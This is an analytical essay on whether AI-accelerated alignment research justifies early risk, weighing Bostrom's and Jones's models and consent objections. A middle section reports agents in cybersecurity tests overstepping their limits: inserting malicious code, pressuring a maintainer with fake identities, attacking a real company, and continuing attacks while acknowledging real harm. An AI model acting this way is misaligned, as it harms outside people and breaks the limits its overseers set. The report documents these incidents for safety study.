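In August, Anthropic said in a public document that its research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure of this in the private version. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

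In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed in current ones. Cotra thinks METR's evidence already shows that Anthropic has met the threshold.

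The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the company has a good deal of freedom to decide when it has crossed such a threshold. The statement matters because a leading developer now officially expects AI to double the pace of its progress, but it does not show whether safety research is keeping up.

### What AI agents did in tests

The evidence on early risk consists of incidents, rather than estimates, in which AI agents acted against people and organisations outside the tests.

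The best-known incident happened at UK AISI in July 2026, during a test of how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some of the actions had limited effects. It also acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that alert people rather than technical barriers prevented worse outcomes.

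Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

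Other incidents did cause harm. Anthropic has described four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, 15 machines installed malicious software that Mythos 5 had published. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions said they were offline.

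Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. But when researchers replayed the incident from various points, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped by chance.

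A separate team at UK AISI reached a similar view of Mythos 5. In replays of the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This makes it hard to explain the attacks as an innocent misunderstanding. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

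Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports milder cases from the company's own tests and everyday internal work, in which Claude worked around restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal.

In all four of the more serious incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models were trying to finish their assigned task. The company found no sign of goals beyond the task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. This counts against the idea that these models were secretly pursuing power, but it is less reassuring about automated alignment research. Agents there would work on difficult problems for long periods, close to a company's most valuable systems, and an agent that does anything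 to finish a task can be dangerous in that setting even if it doesn't want power.

The incidents also provide a check on the alignment scores, because Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. This looks like progress on a known problem, but the newer models acted harmfully only after saying that the situation was simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would behave in other situations.

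### Which quantities have data

Researchers have measured parts of the trade between early and late risk, but mostly not the quantities that the models use.

| Quantity | Evidence by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Speed of capabilities progress | About twice the earlier rate at one company, with wide uncertainty |
| Speed of safety research | Large gains on problems with a clear score, but no overall estimate |
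| Yearly fall in transition risk | None |
| Burst of safety progress once the real system exists | None |
| Hazard from the research systems | Rates of harmful actions in unusual tests, but no estimate of how often these could lead to catastrophe |
| Late risk | Only expert guesses |

The timing model's result depends on whether AI help multiplies safety progress by more than it multiplies the hazard, and nobody has estimated either multiplier from data. A company can count how many benchmarks its agents have improved, but nobody knows how to convert that count into a fall in the probability of catastrophe from, say, 30% to 25%.

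The incident rates are also hard to apply to an agent doing alignment research inside a company, which would face different incentives and safeguards. UK AISI found unauthorised actions in 8% of its runs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only seven runs, in four incidents, with behaviour as severe as in its worst cases. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the agents usually had no opportunity to do such harm.

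The tests so far give some idea of how often research agents misbehave, but no idea of how likely a harmful attempt is to end in catastrophe. The risk depends on both. If agents made 1,000 serious attempts a year, the yearly risk of catastrophe would be 0.1% if each attempt had a one in a million chance of causing one, and almost 10% if the chance were one in 10,000.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the size of the risk. The world would have to run powerful AI systems for about 150 years without a catastrophe to rule out a constant risk of 2% a year with 95% confidence from that record alone.

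## How the answer depends on whose lives count

Deciding whether to trade early risk against late risk requires a judgment about how much it matters when a catastrophe happens, even if both risks are known exactly. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone decides. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who will exist only if humanity survives also count.

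### The same total risk at a different date

In the break-even example, a catastrophe happens in 40 out of 100 worlds whether or not developers use AI for alignment research, but if they do, 25 of the catastrophes come early. Suppose early means after one year, and developers would launch superintelligence after six years either way. Then these 25 catastrophes come five years sooner.

On an impersonal view this hardly matters, because nearly all the value lies in the long future, and 60 worlds have a long future in both cases. On a person-affecting view it is worse, because everyone loses five years in a quarter of the worlds, an average of about a year and a quarter per person.

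But the main attraction of AI help is speed. If it also brings the launch forward from year six to year one, all 40 catastrophes and all 60 successes come five years sooner. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people die in five years, and a superintelligence that could cure disease and ageing might save most of them. For people now alive, an earlier launch is worse if it ends in catastrophe and better if it ends in success, so whether it benefits them overall depends on how much life a success would give them.

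### Why a long future outweighs a long delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued from an impersonal standpoint that the chance that humanity will spread through the reachable universe matters far more than how soon it does. Humanity could then support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay loses a great many of them. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. By his calculation, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

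If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, 1% of it is 10 million years. The break-even delay is usually longer than that. If the chance of survival rises from 72% to 73%, people could give up 1/73 of the future, or almost 14 million years, and still break even. The size of the future population cancels out, so the argument doesn't depend on how many people could live in space.

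The impersonal case for patience depends on how long the future lasts. If humanity lasts another million years, a percentage point of survival chance is worth 10,000 years of delay, far longer than any proposed pause. But if a hazard of 0.1% a year remained even after a successful launch, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and a percentage point would be worth only about ten years. The case therefore relies on the same hope of lasting safety as the "time of perils" argument.

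On the impersonal view, developers who automate alignment research should minimise total risk, regardless of timing. They should accept early risk up to the break-even point, and speed is useful only if it makes survival more likely. A permanent ban on superintelligence could still be nearly as bad as extinction, because existential risk, as Bostrom uses the term, includes the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

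Some people find these conclusions repellent. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, one commenter objected that if every potential person counts, billions of living people become a rounding error. This is a serious objection to relying on the impersonal view alone, but it doesn't justify giving future people no weight.

### Where the 97% comes from

In that paper, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view. He assumes people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age of just over 30. With superintelligence, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

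If launching immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 97.1%.

Bostrom says he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point, and the result holds for much smaller figures. The limit would be 80% if success gave people 200 years, and still 33% if it gave them 60.

He also says that calling a 97% risk acceptable could be "highly misleading". The calculation compares launching now with never launching, but there are other options. In his basic timing model, with safety progress of 10% a year, the launch threshold is just under 19%. The 97% is also a probability of extinction, and some people might survive a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, so on his assumptions the tolerable probability of misalignment could be even higher. An impersonal view would count such a takeover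 as a catastrophe even if some people survived.

Even 19% is probably too high. The model assumes that one person in 40 dies every year, starting immediately. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year out of eight billion, or one in 130. People have about 40 years left on average, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that time. With today's death rate, the same formula gives a launch threshold of about 6%. The rate will rise as people now alive grow older, so the formula is less misleading for a delay of several decades. But for the pauses of a few years that Bostrom mostly recommends, it overstates the deaths from waiting by a factor of about three.

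Launching sooner still greatly benefits people now alive if success would let them live for 1,400 years. In the earlier example, AI brings the launch forward by five years and leaves total risk at 40%. At today's death rate, reaching catastrophe sooner in 40 of 100 cases takes away about two years of life per person on average, while reaching success sooner in the other 60 adds about 29. On a person-affecting view, an earlier launch can therefore be a large benefit even if it doesn't make catastrophe less likely.

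### Impatience and the value of extra years

These calculations treat a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for 5% as much as a year today. In present value, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 and 40 years are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44%. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the limit rises to 72%.

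People may also value each extra year less when they already have many. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, even with $10,000 added to the prize.

The table gives his best waiting times for a system with a starting risk of 50%. Each row after the first adds an assumption to the row above it.

| Assumptions | No safety progress | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
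| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All years count equally | Launch at once | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | Never launch | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years are worth less | Launch at once | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

When safety research is slow, the recommendation ranges from launching immediately to never launching, depending on the assumptions. When it is fast, the recommended wait is between three and four years under all four sets of assumptions. So if AI made safety progress that fast, people who count only existing lives could disagree about patience and still agree on roughly how long to wait.

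### Who gains and who bears the risk

The best launch date also differs from person to person. An early launch may be an 85-year-old's only chance of a longer life, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer one. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore argues that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, should favour an earlier launch.

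The best launch date depends on who counts as worse off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. The old then have little to gain from an early launch and the young have the most to lose, so the best date moves much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse age itself with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but weaker evidence on whether the 900th year is worth as much as the 30th.

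An average also doesn't show who receives the extra years. If only one person in ten gets to live for 1,400 years and everyone else gets the usual 40, average life expectancy is 176 years. The simple formula then allows a 77% risk of extinction, although nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any extra years. One commenter on the paper imagined that only 3,000 billionaires would benefit, which would raise the average by about four and a half hours.

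Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and companies might gain more than others, but he does not analyze this in the paper. This is a big omission, because the people who will decide when to launch are among those most likely to benefit.

### Growth, longer lives and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for the sake of economic growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it runs. To compare the gain with the risk, he expresses the value of a year of life as a multiple of a person's annual consumption. In the United States that multiple is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000.

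Running the AI for another year gains 10% of a year's consumption and loses 1% of the value of a year of life. Continuing is worthwhile until the value of a year of life reaches 10 times a year's consumption. Again, how soon this happens depends on γ, the parameter for how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

If γ is 1, the value of life rises with the logarithm of consumption. That value has to go up by 4, so people should keep the AI running until consumption has multiplied by e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, the value of life rises much faster, so consumption needs to grow by only 57%. People should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

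If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop using the AI when the value of life reaches 5 times consumption. The value of life is already above that, so they should never switch the AI on. Jones says both risks are "completely made up", but the example shows how abruptly the answer can change within the range of expert opinion.

In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting if the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year.

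| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. This limit doesn't apply to halving the death rate, which gives people more years instead of richer ones. To justify a 25% risk, a company would therefore have to promise much longer lives, not just abundance, and the promise would have to be true.

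Jones's planner also counts people born in the future, though at a discount. Lowering the discount rate makes the planner more cautious if AI doesn't lengthen lives. For infinite consumption with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Longer lives mean that more people are alive at any time, and a lower discount rate gives more weight to the future years in which this benefit continues.

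That is compatible with *Astronomical Waste* because the two calculations compare different choices. Jones assumes that people must take the risk now or do without the longer lives forever. If they could wait and get the same lives later at a lower risk, someone who cares about the long future would lose very little by waiting. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model from *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). After correcting a coding error in August 2025, he found that a pause is best in some cases.

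### Gambling with people who have not agreed

Jones also notes that his model rates a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad, though many people feel that they differ. A commenter used a similar comparison to object to Bostrom's paper. Suppose someone could give 3% of humanity 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. Life expectancy would be the same as for a launch with a 97% risk of extinction, yet almost everyone would consider the killing an atrocity. The commenter added that the launch is even worse if future generations matter at all, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

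Bostrom answered that his simple model was never meant to recommend such a risk. He also suggested that holding a lottery and killing the losers may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. The first answer is fair, but the moral difference is harder for a developer to rely on, because a company that launches a dangerous system does more than allow progress.

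Haggstrom's complaint about consent applies at any level of risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) begins with a family whose taxi reaches a drawbridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver does at least ask for their consent. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban on superintelligence, and therefore demands the consent of a solid majority instead.

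Haggstrom also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what people want. Most people would probably reject the whole idea of risking extinction for the chance to live to 1,000, whether the risk was 95%, 20% or 1%. Haggstrom considers it paternalistic to overrule them on the grounds that they haven't thought it through.

Replying to another critic, Bostrom made the related point that we can study what would be good for people without deciding who should choose, just as a surgeon can work out the odds of an operation and leave the decision to the patient. He added that whoever does choose will probably not have much legitimacy anyway. This defends the analysis but doesn't answer the demand for consent, since no company has a plan for asking the people affected. That demand also applies before launch, because developers who run research systems with a 10% risk of early catastrophe are endangering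 everyone's lives during the research too.

### Children and future people

Critics also say that Bostrom leaves out much of what living people care about, such as their children's lives and the survival of humanity. He does discuss families, but expects their members' wishes for one another to roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might want an earlier one for hers.

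That reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue. One commenter argued that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happy lives. Another doubted that ordinary people care so much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates, the slow response to climate change, and a survey in which people did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad. Bostrom said governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served all possible future people. He also said he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but treats it as one member of a "moral parliament" in which several ethical views each have some influence.

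Giving future people a little weight changes the result considerably. The commenter who recoded Bostrom's basic model also ran it for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best launch date moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by the model's formula the risk at launch falls from almost 19% to about 6%. People who still expected to live for a thousand years could make that sacrifice without much hardship. At today's death rate, they would lose even less by waiting.

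### Other ways to live longer

Much of the pressure to hurry comes from assuming that only superintelligence can save people now alive. Commenters on Bostrom's paper listed other possibilities, including better medicine, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, and useful AI tools short of superintelligence. One complained that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is.

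He does calculate the effect of such a breakthrough. If the system already exists and ordinary death rates suddenly fall to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 at a starting risk of 50%, and from 6.3 years to 18 at a starting risk of 80%. At half the discount rate, the longer pauses grow to about 15 and 34 years.

Bostrom doubts that this will happen soon. Research on ageing has been slow, and new treatments need long trials before they reach most of the world. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods of freezing people preserve them well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. He also points out that people now alive face other dangers during a delay, such as a nuclear war that humanity would survive but many of them would not. He thinks the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace if people could become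 safe both individually and collectively.

Automated research makes the alternative more plausible than it looks in his model. An early transformative AI that matched the best humans at alignment research could presumably do medical research too. If it lengthened lives while developers held superintelligence back, fewer people would die during the wait, and the case for accepting a high launch risk would weaken.

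His calculation also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Several commenters feared that a few people might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently, or that it might keep people alive in terrible conditions. The possibility of such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk on either view of whose lives count.

### One set of numbers

The table applies both views to the earlier comparison of baselines, using the same risks. For illustration, we assume that developers launch superintelligence after three years if AI does the research, ten years if there is a pause, and one year if rivals race. We also assume that a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years of life.

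| Plan | Chance that humanity survives | Years of life per person if 1 in 40 die each year | Years of life per person at today's death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does the research | 72% | 940 | 990 |
| Pause, with research by people | 81% | 890 | 1,060 |
| Race | 54% | 740 | 750 |
| Never build superintelligence | 90% | Under 40 | About 40 |

On an impersonal view, the pause is better than using AI, and the seven extra years don't matter. Never building superintelligence gives the best chance of survival, but it is the best plan only if a future without superintelligence would be nearly as valuable as one with it.

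For people now alive, never building powerful AI is by far the worst plan. The choice between using AI for alignment research and pausing is much closer. If one person in 40 dies each year, as in Bostrom's model, AI research gives about 50 more years of life per person than a pause. At today's death rate, a pause gives about 70 more. Counting only people now alive can therefore favor the same plan as counting future people too, but whether it does here depends on the assumed rate of ordinary deaths, which has nothing to do with AI.

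If only the lives of people now alive count, and the risks stayed the same, AI research would be better than a pause longer than roughly 20 years, or somewhat less because those people would be ageing. On an impersonal view, which also counts future people, a pause could still be worthwhile if it lasted millions of years.

All this changes if superintelligence does not lengthen lives. If people have 40 years of life left after a success instead of 1,400, then at Bostrom's death rate they live about 34 more years on average with the pause and about 30 with AI research. Never building superintelligence is then the best plan for people now alive.

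On both the impersonal and person-affecting views, using AI for alignment research is much better than racing, provided success brings longer lives. A company could defend the research plan on either view if it could not get a pause and its rivals would otherwise race. If it could have had a pause, that defence would fail on the impersonal view, and probably on the person-affecting view too.
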